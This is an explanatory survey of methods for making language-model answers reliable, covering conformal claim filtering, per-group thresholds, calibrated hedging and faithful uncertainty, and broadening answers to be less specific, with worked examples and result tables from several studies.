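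In tests on school science questions, Salem and colleagues found that the baseline's selective risk exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the intended 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. Another likely cause is that the procedure tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes, although each 95% limit accounts for testing only one threshold. Some trials may also have exceeded 10% by chance, since the test sets were no larger than the calibration sets.

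### Filtering a long answer claim by claim

A long response can mix true and false claims, so withholding all of it wastes the true ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a way to delete only the doubtful claims. They used GPT-4 to write the responses and to run the filter:

1. The model writes a response, and a further prompt splits it into separate claims.
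2. Each claim gets a score. In the most promising version, the model writes five more responses to the same question, and the score is the number of them that contain the claim.
3. People mark each claim in the calibration responses as true or false.
4. For each calibration response, the developer finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims.
5. The developer sorts these thresholds and takes the one at the conformal position, such as the 90th of 99.
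6. For a new question, the filter deletes every claim that scores below this threshold, and the model joins the rest into a text.

Mohri and Hashimoto illustrate the idea with a response that has Abraham Lincoln born in Idaho. Here is a similar one with invented scores:

| Claim about Lincoln | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| He was the 16th US president | 5 | yes |
| He led the country in the Civil War | 4 | yes |
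| He was born in Idaho | 2 | no |
| He worked as a lawyer | 1 | yes |

The lowest whole-number threshold that leaves only true claims is 3. This threshold also deletes the true claim about his work as a lawyer, because that claim scored lower than the false one. If the 90th of the 99 calibration thresholds is 4, a new response keeps only the claims that appear in at least four of the five extra responses.

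With a target error rate of 10%, at least 90% of filtered responses should contain no false claim. A claim counts as true if a reference, such as a Wikipedia page, implies it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates this rule with a set of true claims as the reference.

Mohri and Hashimoto annotated GPT-4's responses to 50 prompts from each of three datasets:

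| Task | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Search questions | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics | about 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

These are large gains, but 50 responses per task is a small sample. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset in half, using one half for calibration and the other for testing, the average share of fully correct responses was close to the target. The standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points.

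### Why the filter removes so much

A response counts as correct only if every claim in it is true, which is a much harder test for long responses than for short ones. If a response has ten independent claims and each is 97% likely to be true, all ten are true only 74% of the time (0.97^10). To raise that to 90%, each claim would have to be about 99% likely, or 99.5% if the response had twenty claims.

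The threshold also depends on the highest-scoring false claim in each response. If more than 10% of responses contain a false claim that all five extra responses repeat, the only threshold on the five-point scale that meets a 10% target is one that deletes everything. Short answers have the same problem. In the running example, 6% of questions get a wrong answer at the top confidence of 0.95, so the gate can't release any answers under a 5% target unless it picks at random among answers with equal scores.

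Deleting every claim satisfies the guarantee, because an empty response contains no false claims. The method relies on this, since otherwise some responses would have no safe threshold. A filter with a 90% guarantee could therefore return a useful, fully true text 50% of the time and an empty one 40% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the output can be uninformative or even empty, although in their tests on biographies most responses lost about half their claims.

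A filtered text can mislead even when every claim in it is true. One of their prompts asked about John Estes, and GPT-4 listed four people of that name and explained that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered response is accurate, but it describes only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, and a reader who wanted a different John Estes no longer gets the warning.

Mistakes in the calibration labels make a gate even stricter. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, their baseline's coverage with the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% flipped it fell to under 9%. At that rate, about 10% of the answers look wrong even if all of them are right, so almost no threshold can meet a 10% error target.

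### Keeping more of the answer

The filter deletes true claims that score below false ones, so better scores should let it keep more. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, combine four scores, including the frequency count and the model's own rating of each claim. They tune the weight of each score to retain as many claims as possible after conformal filtering.

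This is awkward to train because a claim either passes the threshold or doesn't, and a tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference to the result. During training, Cherian and colleagues replace the yes-or-no rule with a smooth curve such as

σ((score − threshold) / T),

where T controls how steep the curve is. A claim that is 0.1 above the threshold counts as 0.73 of a retained claim when T = 0.1, and as almost exactly 1 when T = 0.01. Small changes in the weights now have small effects that training can follow. Afterwards the developer returns to the ordinary yes-or-no rule and calibrates it on fresh data, which preserves the guarantee.

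On medical questions with a 10% error target, the combined score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for the frequency count alone. This is a substantial improvement, but the filter still deleted most claims. The labels are also a weak point, because GPT-3.5-Turbo checked whether a reference answer supported each claim, and a language model had written many of the reference answers.

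A step in a mathematical solution is worth little without the steps it depends on, so the method in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* keeps a step only if it also keeps every earlier step it relies on. According to Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, this method has to delete up to 60% of true claims to meet strict targets. They extend the smooth training trick to chains of dependent steps and learn a score from up to 30 features, such as a step's frequency, its position and its links to other steps.

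They tested the learned score on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 competition problems. At targets of 92% to 95% fully correct, it kept 60% to 105% more claims than the frequency-based score. The largest gain, 141%, came at a target of 97%, where coverage was within half a percentage point of the target. There, the learned score kept 1.76 claims per solution, compared with 0.73 for the frequency-based score, out of an average of 7.3. About 81% of the solutions had no errors before filtering, and raising that share to about 97% meant deleting three-quarters of the claims, even with the learned score. At targets of 98% and 99%, the filter deleted every claim.

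The gains were smaller on a second dataset with shorter chains of reasoning, and the older score kept more at targets of 92% to 94%. Hittesdorf and colleagues also caution that how they drew the links in entirely wrong solutions affects some of the features, so the advantage may shrink when errors look well structured.

One solution used Vieta's formulas, a valid technique that the model rarely chose when it solved the problem again. All 12 steps were correct, but the frequency-based score rejected every one, while the learned score kept nine. A standard classifier given the same features didn't help, and at strict targets it kept almost nothing. Classifiers usually learn to judge typical claims correctly, but a conformal threshold depends on the few false claims with the best scores.

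Cherian and colleagues also tried relaxing the guarantee. Their system chose a different error target for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reported that target to the reader. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have deleted nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well. The method keeps more content only by accepting a higher risk of error, but the reader learns how reliable each answer is. For biographies, Cherian and colleagues instead relaxed the guarantee by allowing up to three false claims.

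A filter can also avoid cutting up responses altogether. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, have the model write 20 responses and multiply together the confidence scores of the claims in each. Three claims at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.68. The system discards every response below a calibrated threshold and picks one of the rest at random, but it always leaves some chance of abstaining. If m of the 20 responses survive, the probability of abstaining is

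0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × m/20).

That is 10% if all 20 survive, 18% if ten do, 69% if only one does and 100% if none do. The system therefore withholds one answer in ten even when every response passes. (The 0.1 is a setting that the developer can change.)

Emmenegger and colleagues compared this system with claim filtering at the same targets, using Llama 3.3 70B. When the system answered, its responses contained more claims than the filtered ones, and at strict targets GPT-5.4 judged them more complete. The advantage was clearest in mathematics, where filtering left many solutions without a final answer.

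For biographies, the result reversed when the average included abstentions, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography above "I don't know". The biographies that the new system released were also slightly less likely to be entirely true. The comparison may also be biased towards the new system, because the rival filter removed whole sentences and could therefore discard several true details along with a single false one.

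### Guarantees for every group

Developers can guarantee a 90% success rate within each predefined group of questions, such as a topic or difficulty level, if they have enough graded cases from that group. Guaranteeing that rate for every individual question requires strong assumptions about the data.

Cherian and colleagues grouped biographies by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page and found that with a single threshold, the error rate varied with the subject's popularity. Letting the threshold vary by group brought every group's error rate close to the target. The filter then kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

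Salem and colleagues do the same for short answers by arranging the groups in a hierarchy. The method first tests each answer against the threshold for its question's own group. If the answer fails, or if the group has too few cases to certify a threshold, the method tries a broader group. To reach 95% confidence for five groups at once, it requires 99% for each. A group with no errors then needs 44 released answers instead of 29 to support a 10% target.

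They tested three small models on the science questions, with groups based mainly on difficulty. "Over the limit" is the share of 500 trials in which the overall selective risk exceeded 10%:

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Over the limit | Coverage, group thresholds | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 11% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 9% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 9% | 8.4% | 3% |

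Group thresholds improve safety but suppress many more answers. Qwen's suppression rate rises from about 10% with one threshold to about 46% with group thresholds, even though it answers about 87% of the questions correctly without a gate. Its selective risk falls to 1.8%, far below the operator's 10% limit.

Most of the gain from group thresholds comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to give the same coverage as the group thresholds, it protected the groups about as well. For Qwen, the worst-protected group exceeded 10% in 1% of trials under either method. But the group method finds a safe setting automatically, whereas the matched threshold relied on knowing the right coverage in advance, and only the group method comes with a formal guarantee. The version they tested has a slightly weaker guarantee than the strict version, which uses separate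 calibration data at each level of the hierarchy and answers somewhat fewer questions.

### Whether high confidence is enough to assert something

All these methods treat an answer as fit to state if it is probably true. On a stricter view, a plain assertion also needs grounds that other people can inspect and challenge. In intuitionism, the school of mathematics that L. E. J. Brouwer founded, nobody may assert a theorem without a proof, however strong the other evidence for it. Similarly, someone with one ticket out of 1,000 in a lottery has a 99.9% chance of losing, but it seems odd to tell her flatly before the draw that her ticket is a loser, because the only grounds are the odds. If the stricter view is right, raising the threshold can't by itself entitle a system to assert an answer.

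A conformal guarantee is a partial reply, because other people can inspect it. An auditor can read the calibration questions, check the labels and recompute the threshold. But these checks only give grounds for trusting the filter. For example, one of Mohri and Hashimoto's filtered biographies states that the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore was born in 1848, and the guarantee gives the reader no reason to believe that date in particular.

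A model's confidence in a claim can also differ from how well the claim is supported. The frequency-based score rejected every step of the solution with Vieta's formulas because the model seldom took that route, even though the reasoning was laid out for anyone to check. The same filter can accept a popular misconception that has no good grounds if the model repeats it in all five extra responses.

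How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who processes thousands of answers may only need to know how many will be wrong. A doctor who has to justify a single treatment needs reasons that apply to that patient, which an average error rate doesn't provide. A system could release a claim only if it passes the threshold and comes with a source the reader can check. That would answer the objection better, but it would also suppress true claims for which the system had no source.

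## Answering with stated uncertainty

Withholding an answer or deleting a claim removes true statements along with false ones. A hedge keeps the answer and lowers its force. Yona and colleagues (2026) give the example of a group of answers at 60% confidence. If that confidence is well calibrated, 60% of the answers are right, but the confidence level doesn't distinguish them from the wrong ones. To avoid the 40% that are wrong, the model has to withhold the whole group. If it hedges instead, readers still get every right answer, and the wrong ones come with a warning. They compare this to a doctor, who doesn't need to know everything to earn trust but does so by separating firm diagnoses from hypotheses.

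### When a hedge is worth more than silence

In the running example, hedging the 400 withheld answers would give readers 210 right answers and 190 wrong ones. Whether this helps depends on what readers do with a hedged answer. If a plain error again costs 3 points, the gate scores 360 by withholding the 400. The table shows four possible responses, with invented numbers:

| How readers treat hedged answers | Gain from 210 right | Loss from 190 wrong | Total score |
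|---|---|---|---|
| Like plain answers | 210 | 570 | 0 |
| With half the weight | 105 | 285 | 180 |
| They check most of them first | 147 | 95 | 412 |
| They ignore them | 0 | 0 | 360 |

Readers who give hedged answers half the weight are still worse off than with no answer, because this halves the benefit as well as the harm. To make an answer better than none, a hedge has to reduce the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. In the third row, readers who check lose 30% of the benefit of a right answer but avoid five-sixths of the harm of a wrong one.

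More generally, if a hedged right answer earns a points and a hedged error loses b, then under Chow's rule hedging is better than withholding when the probability of being right is above b / (a + b). The 400 doubtful answers are right 52.5% of the time, so hedging them as a group is better if b is less than about 1.1 times a. With the third row's values (a = 0.7 and b = 0.5), the gate should withhold answers below 0.42, hedge those between 0.42 and 0.89, and state the rest plainly. It should therefore hedge the 400 doubtful answers and plainly state the other 600, which at 90% are just above the upper threshold.

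### Intrinsic, linguistic and faithful uncertainty

A model can only hedge selectively if something tells it which answers to hedge. Yona and colleagues (2026) propose using the model's own uncertainty, and distinguish three terms:

- Intrinsic uncertainty is how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if someone asks again.
- Linguistic uncertainty is the doubt that the wording conveys.
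- Faithful uncertainty is a match between the two.

The measure comes from Yona and colleagues (2024). To find the intrinsic confidence in an assertion A, they draw 20 further answers to the same question and count the contradictions:

conf(A) = 1 − (answers that contradict A) / 20.

For each assertion A in a response, dec(A) is the decisiveness of the wording and conf(A) is the model's confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of the response is 1 minus the average gap |dec(A) − conf(A)| over its assertions.

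Suppose a model answers that Obama was born in 1961, and 6 of the 20 further answers give another year, so the confidence is 0.7. A plain statement has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is 0.7. "He was probably born in 1961" would score 1 if readers took "probably" to mean 70%. If the response plainly states both the year and that Obama is an American politician, and no sample contradicts the second claim, the gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.3 and 0. They average 0.15, so the response's faithfulness is 0.85.

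Semantic entropy treats "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" as different answers because the first doesn't imply the second. Counting contradictions leaves the confidence score unchanged in this case, since the two answers are compatible. Yona and colleagues (2024) prefer counting contradictions because models often add details that nobody asked for.

### Early results and a weak baseline

Averaging faithfulness over all questions favours confident models, because a model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence. Yona and colleagues (2024) therefore sort answers into ten bins by confidence and weight each bin equally. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on the resulting measure, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

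The study tested five older GPT and Gemini models on questions about obscure people and works and on real search queries. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score on the obscure questions to 0.70, the best result in the study. Adding worked examples to the prompt brought that score back down to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's to 0.63. Even in the best cases, decisiveness and confidence correlated only weakly, because the models hedged some answers they gave consistently and failed to hedge some they gave inconsistently.

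The baseline of 0.5 makes these scores look better than they are. A model that gave every answer a decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average, for a cMFG of 0.75. That is higher than any score in the study, even though its hedges would give no information about individual answers. *MetaFaith* (2025), a later study of prompts for faithful wording, also computes the rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness, which doesn't reward uniform hedging.

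### How researchers score decisiveness

Yona and colleagues (2024) prompted Gemini Ultra to extract the assertion from a response and rate its decisiveness from 0 to 1, based only on the wording. To check the ratings, they rewrote 100 answers with phrases such as "highly likely" and compared the new ratings with a survey of the probabilities people attach to those phrases. The two generally agreed.

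Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that that survey covers only 18 phrases. They paid workers to rate hedged sentences from four models on a scale from 0 to 100, and kept 1,622 sentences as a test set. With GPT-5 as the judge, the earlier decisiveness prompt had a mean squared error of 278, or a typical error of about 17 points. A simpler prompt reduced the typical error to 14 points. A small model trained on human ratings reduced it to 7 points, at almost no cost.

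This comparison favours the small model, because its training ratings came from the same survey. Tao and colleagues also discarded about three-quarters of the workers' ratings as unreliable, so the test set shows less disagreement than ordinary readers would. Still, when the judge's error is 17 points, a gap of 0.15 between a single answer's decisiveness and its confidence may be due to that error.

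Ghafouri and colleagues trained a model to score the assertiveness of longer texts, using 800 passages that included newspaper comments and Reddit arguments. Individual raters' scores correlated with the group average at about 0.7, so people agree only roughly on how assertive a passage sounds.

### When the model is consistently wrong

A faithful hedge shows whether the model would repeat its answer, but readers usually want to know whether the answer is right. Yona and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy forums. Suppose it always gives the same answer to the same question but answers only 30 out of 100 questions correctly.

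| Wording | Decisiveness | Faithfulness | Gap from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was X." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| "It may have been X, but I doubt it." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The plain statements are perfectly faithful, but 70 of them are confident errors. Yona and colleagues (2024) object to the second wording because it misrepresents the model's internal state. In their 2026 paper, they call faithful errors like these "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. But the second wording would be better for a reader.

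The running example shows a milder version of the problem. Suppose the score of 0.70 on the 400 doubtful answers is the share of samples that agree. Wording faithful to that score would convey 70% confidence, but only 52.5% of these answers are right. As with the overconfident gate earlier, a reader who loses 1.5 points per error would act on all 400 and lose 75 points. If the hedges conveyed 52.5% confidence, the reader would not act on any of these answers.

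Yona and colleagues give two main reasons to prefer faithful hedges, which match the model's internal confidence, to hedges that match its accuracy. First, faithful hedges are more feasible because they require only information the model already contains. Hedges that match accuracy require the model to separate true answers from false ones, and a model that can't do this gives every answer the same hedge. Second, a faithful hedge has a definite meaning for each answer, while calibration only describes groups of answers.

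The feasibility argument is weaker when a developer has graded answers, because recalibration can lower a confidence of 0.70 to 0.525 and keep whatever ranking the samples provide, so the hedges needn't become uniform. A developer should therefore match hedges to accuracy if it has graded answers to the kinds of question users ask, and use faithful hedging otherwise.

### Whether hedging words keep their meaning

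A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but always at the same level of confidence. A developer could then learn the level of confidence behind each of the model's hedges and translate them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency with 13 models on 11 datasets. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence and estimated the confidence in each sentence from repeated samples. For each model and dataset, they defined a hedge's meaning as the average confidence of the sentences that contain it, and they treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too.

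On new questions from the same dataset, these meanings were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On other datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Most models also tended to attach higher confidence to the same hedge, such as "I think", on datasets where they were more accurate.

Different hedges also had similar meanings within a dataset, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of their average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error on new datasets but also one of the narrowest spreads. Its hedges may have looked stable partly because they all meant nearly the same thing.

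The order of the markers was more consistent across datasets, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and plain sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out plain sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it didn't fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. A developer can therefore put some trust in whether a model hedges, but very little in whether it says "probably" or "perhaps".

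### Cautious wording in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and these steps often contain expressions of doubt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared the decisiveness of individual steps with three estimates of confidence, based on hidden states, token probabilities and agreement among ten continuations of the same reasoning, respectively. They tested seven models on five sets of problems in mathematics, science, law and other fields.

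Training on reasoning examples made the wording of two small models more hesitant without lowering their underlying confidence. On graduate-level questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after the training, while its hidden-state confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. Qwen2.5 7B changed in the same direction, from 0.88 to 0.64.

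The high starting scores warrant some caution. Qwen's average decisiveness before training was 0.96, so it scored well on faithfulness because it was confident and almost never hedged. Yona and colleagues (2026) also cite earlier studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models, and the two models here learned only from mathematics and science examples, so the result may not hold for reasoning models in general.

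How well a model's wording matches its confidence also depends on how that confidence is estimated. For whole traces, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 with token probabilities but only 0.10 with agreement among continuations. This is a problem for the idea of faithful uncertainty, because the same wording can be faithful to one estimate of intrinsic confidence and unfaithful to another.

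Gani and colleagues tried two prompts that ask for faithful wording, including one that had worked for other models in *MetaFaith*. Accuracy improved, but average faithfulness barely changed.

### Choosing the hedge from a measured score

Developers can also measure confidence separately and have a second model add the hedge. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* does this in four steps:

1. The model answers the question 20 times, and the share of answers with the same meaning gives a confidence score.
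2. Logistic recalibration, fitted on 30% of the dataset, turns the score into an estimated probability of being right.
3. The system looks up five hedging phrases that convey about that probability.
4. A second model rewrites the original answer using those phrases as a guide.

Three small language models rated each phrase in the phrase list, using sentences whose truth they couldn't check, such as "The neighbour is home." Readers interpret the same phrase differently, so the list stores a distribution of ratings for each phrase. Two phrases can have the same average rating while readers agree much more closely about one than the other.

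The method's "faithfulness" score compares wording with correct answers, so its hedges are meant to match accuracy and not the model's own uncertainty. The table shows averages over five open models for plain answers, for a prompt that asks the model to hedge when uncertain, and for the rewriting method:

| Questions | ECE: plain | Prompt | Rewriting | AUROC: plain | Prompt | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
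| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Rewriting cut the calibration error by about half, while the prompt barely changed it on two of the three datasets. The gains in discrimination were smaller. The agreement score that determined the hedges had an AUROC of only about 0.65, and the hedges can't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones better than that score does. Readers would get a more accurate idea of how often the model is wrong, but only weak guidance about which answers to doubt.

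The three small models that rated the phrases also judged the rewritten answers, so the test is not fully independent of the method, although their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.85 on a separate set of sentences. The results also depend on which confidence score the method uses. With token probabilities on MMLU, the method raised GPT-OSS-20B's penalty for wording that firmly suggested the wrong conclusion from 0.58 to 1.33, while the simple prompt lowered it to 0.53.

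Tao and colleagues report better results from prompting. On SimpleQA, an instruction to hedge raised the AUROC of GPT-5 mini's wording from 0.76 to 0.81 and lowered its ECE from 0.48 to 0.34. They contrast this with the negative findings of Yona and colleagues (2024), but they compare wording with correctness, whereas Yona and colleagues compare it with the model's consistency. Some of the gain may also come from refusals, which Tao and colleagues count as zero confidence when computing AUROC.

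### Training models to hedge

Training could make a model hedge without a separate rewriting step. Yona and colleagues (2024) describe two attempts from 2022. Mielke and colleagues predicted whether a chatbot's answer was correct and used control tokens to match its tone to the prediction. Lin and colleagues trained an early GPT model to state a confidence such as "61%" or "medium confidence" with its answers to arithmetic problems. Band and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to long texts by rewarding a model when its text helped a reader give well-calibrated answers to related questions. Tao and colleagues later fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on hedged answers and found that both calibration and discrimination improved on several question sets.

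All of these methods try to match a model's wording to its accuracy. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty* (Eikema et al., 2025) instead uses supervised fine-tuning to match the wording to the model's own uncertainty. The method samples a model's answers, adds hedges according to how well the samples agree, and trains the model on the hedged versions. Yona and colleagues (2026) consider this approach promising.

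The examples used to teach a model to hedge are fixed, but the model's knowledge changes as it trains. A hedge that was right for the model that produced the examples may be wrong for the model that learns from them. If the examples express doubt about a fact that the model now gives consistently, it learns to hedge without being uncertain. Later training to follow instructions can also make a model more overconfident and weaken the uncertainty signal that its hedges should reflect. Developers may therefore need to produce new examples during training and check the hedges again afterwards.

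### Uniform hedging

A model could also pass a calibration test by hedging every answer. If it prefaced all 1,000 answers in the running example with "I'm about 75% sure," it would be perfectly calibrated, but, as with any constant confidence score, readers couldn't tell which answers were more reliable. With a penalty of 3 points per error, readers would score 0 whether they acted on all the answers or none. If the model hedged only the 400 doubtful answers and readers acted on the other 600, they would score 360.

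Yona and colleagues (2026) agree that uniform hedging is useless and propose that each hedge reflect the model's confidence in that answer. This is a good approach in principle, but a model with poor discrimination will still produce hedges that are nearly uniform in value, even if their wording varies.

### Whether a hedged error is still a hallucination

Yona and colleagues (2026) redefine a hallucination as a confident error, meaning incorrect information given without appropriate qualification. By this definition, the model without a gate produces 250 hallucinations in the running example. If it hedges the 400 doubtful answers, the count drops to 60, although it still gives the same 250 wrong answers. This can look like just relabelling, especially since a developer could hedge every answer and claim to have eliminated hallucinations.

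The word "appropriate" rules out the extreme case of hedging every answer, because a blanket hedge doesn't match the model's confidence. A better defence of the new definition is that hedges can change what readers do. In the earlier table, the total score was 412 if readers checked most of the hedged answers and 0 if they treated them like plain ones. The new definition reflects a real reduction in harm in the first case, but only renames the errors in the second. Developers who use it should therefore still report the total number of errors and how many of them the model stated plainly.

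Yona and colleagues' further claim that the tradeoff between trust and usefulness "dissolves" under their definition is too strong. The gate still sorts answers with the same imperfect scores, so 210 right answers get a warning they didn't need and 60 wrong ones get none. Hedging makes these mistakes less harmful than withholding does, provided that readers respond sensibly, but it doesn't remove them.

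### Copying the style of doubt

A model may learn to sound uncertain without using any internal signal of uncertainty. Yona and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always hedges when a question mentions a rare name. The hesitant wording that Gani and colleagues found after reasoning training may be another example, since the models' confidence didn't fall along with their decisiveness.

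Hedging whenever a question concerns an obscure subject can still help readers, because models make more mistakes about such subjects. This habit fails when the model reliably answers an obscure question correctly or gives inconsistent answers about a famous person. An evaluator can test for it by collecting questions that all mention rare names, including some the model answers consistently and some it doesn't. If the model hedges equally often on both groups, its hedges reflect the type of question rather than its uncertainty.

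Yona and colleagues suggest other tests, such as comparing a model's reports about itself with another model's predictions, or inserting a concept into the model's hidden states and checking whether it can report the change. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* largely avoids the problem by using a measured score to select hedging phrases, so the model that answers doesn't have to detect its own uncertainty. This method requires 20 answers for every question.

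## Answering less specifically

A system can give a less specific answer instead of hedging. Suppose a model says a woman was born on 12 March 1931, and the developer asks it the same question 100 times. Forty answers give that date, 30 give other days in March 1931, 25 give other dates between 1930 and 1933, and five give dates elsewhere in the twentieth century.

| Answer | Samples that fit | Days it allows | Information |
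|---|---|---|---|
| "12 March 1931" | 40 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "March 1931" | 70 | 31 | 0.67 |
| "the early 1930s" | 95 | 1,461 | 0.31 |
| "the twentieth century" | 100 | 36,525 | 0 |

Each answer follows from the one above it, so it is at least as likely to be true, but it tells the reader less. (The formula for the last column comes later.)

### An answer as a set of possibilities

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, borrow an idea from philosophical logic and treat a claim as the set of "possible worlds" in which it is true. "March 1931" allows more worlds than "12 March 1931", and "I don't know" allows all of them. Abstention is therefore the far end of a scale of vagueness, and a system can stop anywhere along it. Their method works as follows:

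1. The model answers a question 100 times.
2. A language model lists the distinct answers. The system matches each sample to the closest one and counts the matches.
3. Starting from the most frequent answer, the system adds the answers most similar to it, which produces a series of larger and larger groups.
4. For each group, a language model writes a claim that fits every answer inside the group and none outside it.
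5. The system gives the claim for the smallest group that covers at least λ of the 100 samples.

Similarity matters in the third step because an arbitrary group is hard to describe. If the most frequent date for Brexit is 2020, the system adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019. In the fourth step, the prompt presents the group as the beliefs of someone who may be mistaken. Without this framing, the language model often ignored answers it identified as false. In one example in the prompt, the possible answers are Pelé, Maradona and Messi, while Ronaldo, Zidane and Cruyff are ruled out, and the broader claim is that the best footballer of all time comes from South America.

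In the birth date example, λ = 60 gives "March 1931" and λ = 80 gives "the early 1930s". But 80 samples can agree on something false, so the developer must choose λ using graded questions. Split conformal calibration would require that raising λ never turns a true answer into a false one, but it can, because a language model writes the claims. Jiang and colleagues therefore use Learn-Then-Test. For each λ, this method tests the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds a limit ε, and it accepts λ only if the graded answers make that hypothesis implausible.

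The method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 90%, that the calibration questions will yield a λ whose error rate on new questions from the same source is at most ε. Every question gets an answer, so the error rate among released answers is the same as the error rate over all questions, and ε limits both.

### Results on short questions

Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer questions from SimpleQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and had GPT-4o write the broader claims. Accuracy rose with λ on both datasets and stayed just above the guaranteed minimum. On SimpleQA, the small model's broader answers were right more often than GPT-4o's exact answers, which are right 38% of the time.

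GPT-4o had the harder task, however, because it had to give the exact answer. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, Llama answered "Kiev", which was wrong, but the broadest version of its answer, "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", counted as right. The guarantees were also lenient. In an earlier preprint, Jiang and colleagues tested values of ε between 55% and 95% on SimpleQA, so even the strictest allowed more than half of the answers to be wrong.

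They also compared the method with abstention based on the same 100 samples. For example, they matched a gate that declined 60% of the questions with broader answers that covered 60% of the samples on average. The broader answers were far more accurate on SimpleQA, and their accuracy rose more steadily on Natural Questions. But declining 60% of the questions may withhold much more or much less information than broadening every answer, so the comparison doesn't show which system is more useful.

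The full method takes a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 3,770 of these rewrites to broaden a claim in a single step. The prompt specifies how confident the model should be, from "guess" to "certain". They tested three differently trained versions on individual claims from biographies. All three raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported and followed the requested confidence level better than the model without fine-tuning.

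The trained model broadened some claims more than others. In examples from the preprint by Jiang and colleagues, it left the claim that the United States was founded on 4 July 1776 unchanged at three confidence levels. It changed Miguel Díaz's birth date from 8 May 1994 to 1994, and then to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The last version is useless and isn't a broader form of the original claim.

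### Why accuracy rewards empty answers

The SimpleQA grader normally accepts only exact answers, so Jiang and colleagues changed its instructions to also accept correct but less specific ones. Under the new instructions, "Somebody wrote it" is an acceptable answer to "Who wrote *The Great Gatsby*?" A system could reach 100% accuracy by answering every question this way.

The usual measures for gates don't detect this. A model that gave such an answer to all 1,000 questions in the running example would have 100% coverage and no errors, so it would appear to beat the perfect gate, which answers only 750.

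Jiang and colleagues argue that their system avoids trivially true answers because its accuracy stays close to the guaranteed minimum. This is only weak evidence, since a system could have the same accuracy if it gave trivially true answers to some questions and exact but wrong answers to the rest. An evaluation needs to measure how informative the answers are as well as how often they are true.

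### Measuring lost information

One way to measure this is to count the possibilities that an answer leaves open. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, compare that number with the number of possibilities before the answer:

information = 1 − log(possibilities left) / log(all possibilities).

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London. The information in the claim that someone was born in London is 1 − log(20,313) / log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39, on a scale where a claim true of everyone scores zero. The broader claim that someone was born in England, which is true of 135,340 people, scores 0.28, so it keeps about 70% of the information in "London".

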